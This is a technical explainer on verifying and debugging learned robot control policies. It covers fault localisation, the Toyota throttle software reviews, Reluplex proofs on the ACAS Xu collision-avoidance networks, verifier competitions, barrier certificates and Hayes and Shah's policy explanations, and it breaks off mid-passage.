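# Verifying and debugging learned robot control policies

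## Why reading the code does not explain a learned controller

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into movement. Engineers have long written controllers by hand, as rules and equations that a colleague could read and check. Many robots now run learned controllers, which are made by a training algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers until the robot reproduces recorded demonstrations, or until it scores well at a task by trial and error. The code that runs on the robot is often short, but reading it explains little because the robot's behaviour depends on those numbers.

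Engineers have long checked software by reading it (inspection), proving things about it (formal verification) and looking for the statement that caused a failure (fault localisation). Each method depends on assumptions about how a program stores its logic, and a small example shows where learned controllers cause problems for those assumptions.

### A cart in a corridor

Take a delivery cart that drives along a hospital corridor. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: here, the distance to the nearest obstacle, the speed, and whether the floor is wet. Its *actions* are to brake or to drive on. A *policy* is the rule by which the cart picks an action from what it senses. An engineer might write the policy like this:

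```
1  read distance and floor_wet
2  if floor_wet:
3      limit = 1.0
4  else:
5      limit = 1.5
6  if distance < limit:
7      brake
8  else:
9      drive on
```

The cart runs these lines many times a second. Braking changes the speed and the distance, which changes the next reading. The controller and its surroundings form a *closed loop*, in which a small error at one step changes every later input and can lead the robot into situations nobody tested. A *rollout* is one recorded run from a starting situation to success, failure or a time limit.

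A neural network can replace lines 2 to 9. It multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and passes the output to another layer that does the same. A modest network for the cart has three inputs, two layers of 64 units and a score for each of the two actions. Its code takes about four lines, which compute layer one, layer two and the scores, then pick the action with the higher score. The code uses 4,546 adjustable numbers, and no single weight represents the braking limit on a wet floor.

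A graphical model also stores decisions in numbers. It represents variables as nodes and their probabilistic dependencies as links. Suppose that the cart's model links "obstacle ahead" to "sensor alarm", and that obstacles are present 10 percent of the time. The sensor raises the alarm 90 percent of the time when there is an obstacle and 20 percent of the time when there isn't. After an alarm, the probability of an obstacle is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 0.33. If the cart brakes only above 0.5, it drives on. Lowering the stored false-alarm rate from 20 to 5 percent raises the probability to 0.67, so the cart brakes, although no line of the program has changed. The nodes have names, which makes the model easier to interpret than a network's weights.

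### Inspection needs readable logic

A reader can find a fault in the handwritten policy without switching the cart on. A cart moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 2 metres per second on a dry floor, with a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.33 metres, so the limit of 1.5 metres is enough. On a wet floor, the deceleration might fall to 0.8 metres per second squared. The cart would then need 2.5 metres, which is more than line 3 allows.

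NASA's study of Toyota's throttle software shows how much such reading can reveal. In 2010, after complaints of cars accelerating on their own, the US road-safety regulator asked NASA to look for electronic causes. The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes four months of work on the source code of the 2005 Camry's engine computer. The team ran several static analysers, programs that scan source text for suspicious patterns without executing it, and found little overlap between their warnings. One tool flagged a 16-byte array that the code filled with 17 bytes; the engineers traced the overflow and found it harmless. They counted 200 functions longer than 75 lines and 11,528 changeable variables that more than one part of the program could access. They also identified a specific variable, s2s_eafsfb_gaind,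 that tasks of different priority used without the protection that Toyota's coding rule 651 appears to require.

NASA identified no path to unintended acceleration in more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code. In its main report, it added that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", since no reasonable amount of analysis could show that such complex software is free of errors. The U.S. Department of Transportation was less careful in its public announcement, which quoted its secretary, Ray LaHood: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

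A lawsuit over a fatal 2007 Camry crash then gave a second team access to the code for about 18 months. In his slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, disputed several facts that NASA had relied on. He found that the stack, a fixed area of working memory, could become 94 percent full, not counting recursive calls, whereas Toyota had told NASA 41 percent. The variable holding the target throttle angle had no backup copy, though NASA believed that the software always kept one for critical variables. One task handled the throttle command and also contained all five fail-safe modes, so if it stopped, both would be disabled. In a vehicle test with that task stopped, the car accelerated past 90 miles per hour from a set speed of 68, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. Barr could not be certain which defect caused the crash, partly because restarting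 the car erased the evidence. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013). Toyota settled within hours and said that it strongly disagreed with the verdict.

Readable code gave both sides specific things to argue about, namely a variable without a copy, a percentage of memory, and a task with two jobs, but it did not produce agreement. If the throttle policy had been a neural network, the same engineers could usefully have checked the array bounds and the stack of the surrounding program, but they still would not have known which pedal and sensor readings would open the throttle.

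### Verification needs a specification and a model

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a system meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setting as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a relation listing the states each action can lead to from each state, the possible starting states, and labels recording which simple facts hold in each state. A behaviour is a sequence of states, and a specification defines which sequences are acceptable.

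Engineers often write specifications in a temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". In linear temporal logic, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". For the cart, □¬collision requires that it never hits anything, and ◇delivered requires that it eventually arrives. A cart that never moves satisfies the first formula but not the second. Signal temporal logic extends this to measured quantities and time intervals, and can also give the margin by which a rollout satisfies a rule. If the cart must stay at least 0.5 metres from obstacles and its closest approach in a rollout was 0.7 metres, it satisfied the rule by 0.2 metres.

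*Model checking* explores every possible execution of such a model. With distances up to 10 metres and speeds up to 2 metres per second, both in steps of 0.1, and a floor that is wet or dry, the cart has about 4,000 states. A computer can follow the policy from each state and either confirm the specification or return a *counterexample*, a specific situation that violates it, such as a wet floor, a speed of 2 metres per second and an obstacle one metre away. NASA used a model checker called Spin on parts of the Toyota throttle software. The issues it found all depended on unrealistic timing delays, and the team could not connect any of them to unintended acceleration.

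A proof of this kind covers only the model and the stated property, so the cart can still crash if the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one. Both the model and the property are harder to write down for a learned controller. Stating "never hit a person" for a policy that works from camera images would require a formula for which arrays of pixels contain a person, and nobody has one. Verifying the closed loop also requires a model of how each action changes the next image. Checking every possible image separately is infeasible, because a greyscale image of only 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, has about 10^9864 possible values. Proof methods for networks therefore reason about whole ranges of inputs at once, and they work best when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning, as in the aircraft controller of the next section.

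*Falsification* searches for a situation in which the system violates its specification, and requires only a way to run the system and score the result. Finding a counterexample proves that a fault exists, but failing to find one does not prove that the system meets its specification, because the search has not covered every case.

### Fault localisation needs a faulty line

Suppose the cart makes ten test runs towards a parked bed, six on a dry floor and four on a wet one. It stops in time on all the dry runs. On the wet floor it hits the bed three times and stops once because it happened to be moving slowly. Spectrum-based fault localisation uses only which lines executed in each run and whether the run passed. A line is suspect if it is common in failing runs and rare in passing ones.

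The best-known early tool, Tarantula, coloured source lines by a score of this kind, and much later work has consisted of trying other formulas. *Ochiai*, which software researchers borrowed from molecular biology, proved more accurate on several benchmarks, according to the history in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026). For a statement s, *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026) gives it as

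failed(s) / √(total failed × (failed(s) + passed(s)))

where failed(s) and passed(s) count the failing and passing runs that executed s. The cart's program scores as follows.

| Lines | Failing runs (of 3) | Passing runs (of 7) | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (limit on a wet floor) | 3 | 1 | 3/√(3 × 4) = 0.87 |
| 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 3 | 7 | 3/√(3 × 10) = 0.55 |
| 5 (limit on a dry floor) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

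The faulty line ranks first because the program branches. The wet-floor rule has its own line, which runs only when the rule applies.

If the neural network controls the cart instead and fails on the same three runs, its code has no branch for wet floors, and every line runs at every step of every run. Each line is therefore executed in three failing and seven passing runs, so all the lines score 0.55 and the scores give no information about where the fault is. For a line that always runs, the formula reduces to the square root of the overall failure rate, here √0.3, whatever the line does.

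Ties also make faults hard to locate in ordinary software. *Improving Compiler Bug Isolation by Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) describes a compiler fault with one failing and three passing test programs, all of which used the faulty file. The file scored 0.5 and ranked 23rd in the list of suspects. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) found that, in programs with one planted fault each, the best predictor of whether a tool could find the fault was the number of statements tied with it. In a network's code, every statement is tied.

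A tool can score something other than lines of code. For example, a unit in a network may output zero on one input and not on another, so the tool can record which units were active. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It scores voxels, the small cells of a three-dimensional grid. Finer detail does not always help. In the compiler study, it improved the ranking for 47 of 120 faults and worsened it for 34. It is also unclear what a "faulty" unit would be, since training sets all the weights together and the cause of a failure may lie in the data. The roboticists Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah responded to this kind of difficulty by letting people query the controller about its behaviour.

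### Finding the line may not be enough

Even with a perfect ranking, a programmer cannot tell from the code alone that line 3 of the cart's program is wrong. The line gives only the limit, 1.0, and the programmer must know how far the cart slides to see the error.

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso tested whether ranked lists help people in practice. They gave 34 graduate students in software engineering, some with years of industry experience, 30 minutes to fix a fault in each of two programs. The first was a 2,403-line Tetris game in which square blocks rose when the player rotated them. The second was NanoXML, a 4,408-line library that reads structured text files. The tool listed statements in order of their Tarantula score, and clicking on one opened it in the editor.

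In the main experiment, 24 participants used the list for one task and ordinary debugging tools for the other. On Tetris, they took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The ten strongest participants, who finished both tasks, averaged 8 minutes 51 seconds with the list and 14 minutes 28 seconds without it, a statistically significant difference. On NanoXML, the harder task, the list made no significant difference.

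The other ten participants had the list for both tasks, but for half of them Parnin and Orso had secretly moved the faulty statements. They moved the Tetris fault from 7th place down to 35th and the NanoXML fault from 83rd up to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect. Participants jumped around the list looking for statements that fitted a hunch instead of working down it in order, and four of those with the demoted Tetris fault found it through another statement in the same function. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect of rank.

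Logs showed that ten participants clicked on the faulty statement, but only one of them then stopped using the tool. The others continued for another ten minutes on average, and they spent 61 percent of their time inspecting statements after the faulty one had already been on the screen. Parnin and Orso concluded that "perfect bug understanding", the assumption that a programmer who looks at a faulty statement will recognise it as faulty, is generally unrealistic. Participants asked for the values of variables, the related test cases and some reason for a statement's place in the list.

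The list also helped people repair the right fault, which the times do not show. Several people without it stopped the Tetris failure by changing the rotation code but left the real fault, a wrong setting for the number of orientations of the square, in place. Nobody who used the list for the repair did this. For NanoXML, everyone also received an error trace that pointed towards the problem, which may have made the list less useful. The study covered two faults in unfamiliar programs and did not involve robots. But if skilled readers needed ten more minutes with a faulty line of Java in front of them, a tool that points to a weight in a network, which has no meaning by itself, can hardly be enough.

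### How to read trial counts

Where reading and proof fall short, the evidence about a learned controller comes mostly from running it, and robot experiments are often small. A success rate from a few trials needs a *confidence interval*: a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, 95 percent of such ranges would contain the true rate. A common choice is the Wilson interval. For a success rate p in n trials its ends are

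(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The cart failed in three of ten runs. According to the table of Wilson intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), its true failure rate could be anywhere from 11 to 60 percent. A controller that succeeds in all ten trials could still have a true success rate as low as 72 percent. With twenty successes in twenty trials, the lower limit rises to about 83 percent, which *Physical AI* (2026) calculates with a slightly different formula.

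A series of trials with no failures can easily make people overconfident. If a robot fails with probability f, the chance of 64 clean runs in a row is (1 − f)^64. For a robot that fails once in 50 runs on average, this is 27 percent. The chance falls to 5 percent only when f reaches about 4.6 percent. After 64 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 4.6 percent by this calculation, or 5.7 percent at the upper end of the Wilson interval. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the first limit.

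Comparing two policies takes more trials than most people expect. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the uncertainty in a single task's success rate at about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials, when the rate is near one half. It recommends at least 100 trials for claims about individual tasks. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. Running both policies from the same starting situations reduces the number needed, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 matched pairs as enough to detect a 20-point difference. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a method that stops testing as soon as the evidence suffices and can score partial progress as well as success. It cut the trials needed by up to 70 percent compared with a fixed-size test.

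These formulas assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Runs that share an operator or a table set-up may succeed or fail together, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If the claim is that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects, the sample size is the number of objects, not the number of pick-ups. Sixty-four runs without a failure on a dry floor can't be used to estimate the failure rate on a wet one. A falsification search can't provide a failure rate either, because it looks for bad situations on purpose. If it finds twenty crashes, we know that those crashes can happen, but not how often the cart would meet those situations in an ordinary week.

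## Proving properties of a neural controller: the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It measures the position and movement of a nearby aircraft, the *intruder*, and advises its own aircraft whether to keep its course or turn. In the original design, a lookup table gives the advisory for each combination of measurements. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for the certified computers on aircraft. Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

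The system uses seven quantities: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There is a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six layers with 300 units in total. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

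Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so any number of tests leaves some inputs untested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that can prove a property for every input in a range.

### From a requirement to a search

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, each consisting of ranges for the inputs and a condition on the scores. Property 3, for example, covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at more than 950 feet per second. In that situation "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex searches the ranges for a counterexample, an input that breaks the condition. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

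The difficulty comes from the rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). Without them, each score would be a linear formula in the inputs, and standard algorithms could answer the question quickly.

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5)

and suppose that an engineer wants to prove y ≤ 0.6. The simplest method computes a range for each unit separately. The first unit outputs a value between 0 and 1 and the second a value between 0 and 0.5, so y lies in [−0.5, 1]. This is too loose for the proof. To reach y = 1, the first unit would have to output 1, which requires x = 1, while the second output 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5. Interval arithmetic has lost the fact that both units depend on the same x.

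The engineer can split the range at x = 0.5, where the second unit switches on. Below that point, the second unit outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above it, both units pass their inputs on unchanged. Plain intervals still give [0, 1] for this half, but if the verifier keeps the terms as expressions in x, the x terms cancel and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5, and the property holds.

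Newer tools can often avoid the split through *linear bound propagation*, which encloses each undecided unit between straight lines. For any x, relu(x − 0.5) is at least α(x − 0.5) when the slope α is between 0 and 1. So y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5), and the right-hand side is at most 1 − α/2 on the range. A slope of 0 gives the useless bound of 1 again, while a slope of 1 gives 0.5 and proves the property in one step. Finding good slopes automatically is much of the skill in building a modern verifier.

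### Why splits multiply

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n undecided units can lead to 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives at most about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one, or ruling one out, is as hard as deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. No known algorithm solves all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size. One step of the original proof was meant to force the inputs close to 0 or 1, but every input between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition it used. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) replaces that condition with x − relu(2x − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy,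 so the result stands.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Reluplex relies on real networks being easier. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. Each ReLU gets two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output, and the program at first allows values that violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations one by one, and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only after five corrections to that unit. It also tightens the bounds on every variable as it runs, which often shows that a unit is always on or always off within the range. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 percent of the units settled all the others.

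General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simple test problems from two of the networks, with a four-hour limit for each problem. Reluplex solved all eight, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, two other solvers solved two each, and another two solved none.

### What Reluplex found

The table gives the results for the ten properties. Each time is the total for all the networks in that row, excluding runs that timed out.

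| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
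| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
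| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy. The developers planned to retrain the network, and later researchers have looked for ways to repair the weights directly.

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues concluded that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The tool had found a mistake in the specification, which is useful, but it could not distinguish this from a mistake in the networks, so someone who knew the system had to decide which it was.

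In another experiment, Katz and colleagues picked five inputs to one network and tested whether changing each input value by up to δ could alter the advisory. For one input, Reluplex proved in 6 seconds that no change up to 0.01 could do so, but it needed about four hours to prove the same for changes up to 0.1, because more units can be either on or off in a larger range. For another input, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory and proved that no change up to 0.025 could.

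Reluplex works with rounded numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of the simplex algorithm and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

### Faster verifiers

ACAS Xu is now a standard test problem in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes 186 ACAS Xu problems, made up of properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The time limit for each problem was 116 seconds, whereas property 6 alone had taken Reluplex 50 hours. Much of the speedup comes from linear bound propagation, which the leading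 tools combine with splitting and which graphics processors can compute for many cases at once.

Seven tools took part in the final evaluation. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150, and the organisers scaled the results so that the best tool on each of the 16 main benchmarks received 100. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers for it. Three of the other tools gave answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and can report that a property holds without having proved it.

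The organisers also found, for the first time, that some counterexamples broke a property on the machine that produced them but not on the machine used for scoring, because the two rounded differently. They therefore published a second ranking that tolerates differences of up to one millionth. Nearly all the competing tools analyse a network as a mathematical formula, but the software on a robot computes only an approximation to that formula.

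### Checking the C code instead

Another approach is to translate the network into a C program and check it with an ordinary software verifier. These tools look for crashes and failed assertions, and they can account for the exact rounding of each operation. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

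On average, a verifier gave the correct answer for 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 percent. For the rest, it ran out of time or memory, stopped with an error, or returned "unknown".

| Category | Programs | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with limited sensitivity to their inputs | 108 | 9.8% | 0 |
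| Logic puzzles encoded as networks | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0 |
| Error-correcting (Hopfield) networks | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Controllers trained by reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0 |
| Networks that estimate probability densities | 35 | 0% | 0 |

The controllers matter most for robotics. They balance a pole on a cart, steer an aircraft back into formation and dock a spacecraft. Only one verifier, CBMC, gave any correct answers for them, 80 out of 296. It also gave the most correct answers overall, 371, but raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring faulty programs safe, and did so for ten programs. ESBMC, which all five authors have helped to develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

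Many of the false alarms arose because the verifiers did not model the functions of the C mathematics library properly. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, which eliminated almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's false alarms on the affected programs but hardly changed the number of correct answers.

Network size was the other obstacle. ESBMC solved only the six simplest of the 96 polynomial problems. Of the 16 problems it solved on networks with limited sensitivity, 10 involved the smallest networks, whose layers are four units wide. Manino and colleagues put the software verifiers' upper limit at roughly the size of the controllers and density networks, which have 64 to 512 units. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which is within that range. Results have not changed much with newer versions of the tools. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the 912 problems but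 got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

The rounding errors that motivate this work are real but tiny. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the ReLU, always rises as x rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003, so a proof that it never decreases would not hold for the running program. An error in the seventh digit would change an ACAS Xu advisory only if two scores were almost equal. A property proved with a comfortable margin should therefore usually still hold in the running program, but one proved with a very small margin may not. Other researchers have used such discrepancies to construct inputs that violate properties a verifier had proved.

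### One decision and the whole flight

Even a perfect proof of property 3 covers only a single decision. It shows that a network will not advise "clear of conflict" in a certain situation, but not whether the aircraft then miss each other. The same limitation applies to the delivery cart's handwritten policy. The cart always brakes when it is within 1 metre of an obstacle on a wet floor, but at 2 metres per second that is too late to avoid a collision.

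A proof about the closed loop has to model how the aircraft move. For ACAS Xu, it also has to track the switching between networks, because each advisory helps determine which network makes the next decision. Katz and colleagues did not attempt such a proof, but they suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of a lookup-table controller from the same family, which had identified regions where no collision could occur.

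*Reachability analysis* follows a whole set of states through the loop. It computes every action the controller might take from those states, then every state those actions might lead to, and repeats this up to a time limit. If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period.

Suppose that the cart starts 3.0 to 3.2 metres from a parked bed on a wet floor, moving at 1.9 to 2.0 metres per second. The policy does not brake at these distances, so after half a second the cart is 2.0 to 2.25 metres from the bed. Stopping on this floor takes 2.26 metres even from 1.9 metres per second. The cart will therefore hit the bed from every start in these ranges, even if the policy brakes at that point.

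The method's main weakness is that the computed set can include impossible states. In this calculation, it includes a cart 2.25 metres from the bed at 2.0 metres per second, which would have had to start 3.25 metres away, outside the original range. Such states accumulate from step to step, and the loose bounds on a neural controller's outputs add more. After enough steps, the set may overlap an obstacle that no real cart could reach. Toolboxes such as CORA and NNV, which placed fourth and fifth in VNN-COMP 2025, limit this accumulation by using shapes that preserve some of the relationships between variables. VNN-COMP mostly tests properties of a network's outputs, while a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for closed loops with neural controllers.

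### Certificates

A *certificate* is a function that assigns a number to each state, together with a proof that the number changes in the right way from every state in a region. Because this condition holds at each moment, the conclusion has no time limit, and there is no need to follow the system step by step.

A *Lyapunov function* certifies that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every movement the controller produces. The system must therefore approach the target, as a ball with friction comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl.

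A *barrier certificate* shows that a system never enters an unsafe region. For the cart, a suitable function is the distance left over after braking,

B = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the deceleration. While the cart brakes, d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate a, so B changes at the rate −v + v = 0. If B starts at zero or above and the cart brakes, B stays there and the cart stops in time. On a wet floor at 2 metres per second, B reaches zero 2.5 metres from the obstacle. The handwritten policy waits until 1 metre, where B is −1.5.

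For more complicated systems, engineers can train a neural network to serve as B. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, consider systems in which the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input. A *control barrier function* B must be negative at every unsafe state, and wherever B(x) ≥ 0 it must satisfy

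∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇B(x)·g(x)u + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

Here ∇B is the gradient of B, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first two terms give the rate at which B changes under the best available control. The condition lets B fall while it is well above zero, but at B = 0 some control must keep it from falling.

The condition contains the network's gradient and the physics, so the usual bounds on the network's output are not enough. Vertovec and colleagues bound the output, the gradient and the physics between linear functions, and divide the state space into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions. If the bounds prove that the condition holds throughout a triangle, that triangle needs no further checking. If they prove that the condition fails, the candidate is invalid. Otherwise the program splits the triangle across its longest edge and checks both halves.

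The method verified all six test networks on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. Two networks with two layers of 64 units took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal, a solver used in earlier work. dReal timed out on a third network of the same size and on a larger one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, while the new method took 25 and 145 seconds. The hardest case took 36 minutes and just over 3 million regions, although its network was no larger than the first three. Verification time thus depends heavily on the system as well as on the network. All the test systems had between two and four state variables, whereas a robot arm with seven joints has fourteen, a position and a speed for each joint.

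A control barrier function shows that a safe action exists, but a learned policy may still choose an unsafe one. Engineers can use the function as a filter that overrides unsafe choices, or they can verify a certificate together with a particular policy. One VNN-COMP benchmark verifies the two together for nine control tasks with two to six state variables, combining the certificate, the policy and the physics in a single network.

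### The reach of a proof

The great advantage of a proof is that it covers every input in its range. A proof of property 3 rules out violations in all the situations the property describes, except those caused by rounding errors. The proof also holds however often each situation occurs, which testers seldom know.

Those situations can be a small part of what an aircraft encounters. Property 3 covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, while the properties with the widest ranges extend to about 60,000 feet. It does not cover an intruder approaching head-on from 3,000 feet away. Property 5 allows the intruder's heading to vary by less than a third of a degree. An engineer could add more properties, but someone has to decide the right advisory for each region, and the networks exist because a table of those decisions was too large to store.

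Closed-loop proofs also depend on the model of the physics. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the task is to prove that a neural controller stabilises a small drone. The benchmark models the drone's motion with a second neural network trained to approximate the usual equations. This makes the problem easier for the tools, but the proof then applies to the approximation.

Cameras make the modelling even harder. Another benchmark is based on an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A generative network produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. This reduces the verifier's inputs to four, but the proof covers only images that the network can produce.

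The newest robot policies are also much larger and use other kinds of computation. Transformers, the networks behind vision-language-action models, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, which makes tight linear bounds harder to find. The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2025 had two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, whereas a vision-language-action model typically has billions. Their designers had simplified them so that the verification tools could handle them, and they classified about 60 percent of small photographs correctly. The task was to prove that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 would not change the classification. Diffusion policies add a further difficulty. They refine random noise into a movement over several passes through a network, so a verifier would have to carry its bounds through every pass and allow for every possible starting noise.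 None of the competition's 25 benchmarks included a diffusion policy.

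## Asking the controller questions: Hayes and Shah's policy explanations

A verifier can check only properties that someone has written as formulas. People who work beside a robot tend to ask less formal questions, such as why it just ignored a part on the bench. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents algorithms that answer such questions from a record of the robot's behaviour.

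Hayes and Shah argued that code-based debugging mostly doesn't apply when a robot's logic is contained in a statistical or graphical model. A debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen line and displays its variables, would show only one of several thousand multiplications in the delivery cart's neural network. They were also thinking of the robot's co-workers, who may not read code or may be unable to find the part that concerns them.

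Their system works from what the controller does, so it can treat a handwritten program and a neural network the same way. The 2020 review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* classifies the method as post hoc (it explains a finished controller) and domain-agnostic (it is not tied to one task).

### From a log to a sentence

A programmer first marks the variables in the controller's code that describe the situation and the functions that make the robot act. For the cart, the variables could be the distance, the speed and the state of the floor, and the functions could be those for braking and driving on. While the robot runs, either in reality or in simulation, the system logs each call to a marked function together with the values of the marked variables.

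The system builds a graph from this log. Each node is a state the robot has been in, and each link is an action that took it from one state to another. The system counts the links to estimate the probability of each transition. For example, if the cart braked 20 times in some state and came to rest 18 times, the estimated probability of stopping is 0.9. The result is a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. The graph also shows which action the controller chose in each state.

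A list of logged states is hard to read, so the system describes states using *predicates*, which are yes-or-no tests with a phrase attached. "The floor is wet" is a predicate, and so is "an obstacle is within 1 metre", which is true whenever the logged distance is below 1. The system can use predicates to find all the states that match a phrase in someone's question, or to find phrases that fit a set of states.

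Suppose the cart's neural network has learned the same rule as the handwritten policy, including the fault on wet floors. An engineer supplies three predicates and gets the following combinations from the log.

| Obstacle within 1 m (A) | Obstacle within 1.5 m (B) | Floor wet (W) | Logged action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | brake |
| yes | yes | no | brake |
| no | yes | yes | drive on |
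| no | yes | no | brake |
| no | no | yes | drive on |
| no | no | no | drive on |

To describe when the cart brakes, the system could simply join the three braking rows with "or":

(A and B and W) or (A and B and not W) or (not A and B and not W)

This is correct but clumsy, and with more predicates it would be unreadable. The system therefore looks for the shortest equivalent formula, a process called *Boolean minimisation*. Hayes and Shah illustrate it with two conditions, C1 and C2:

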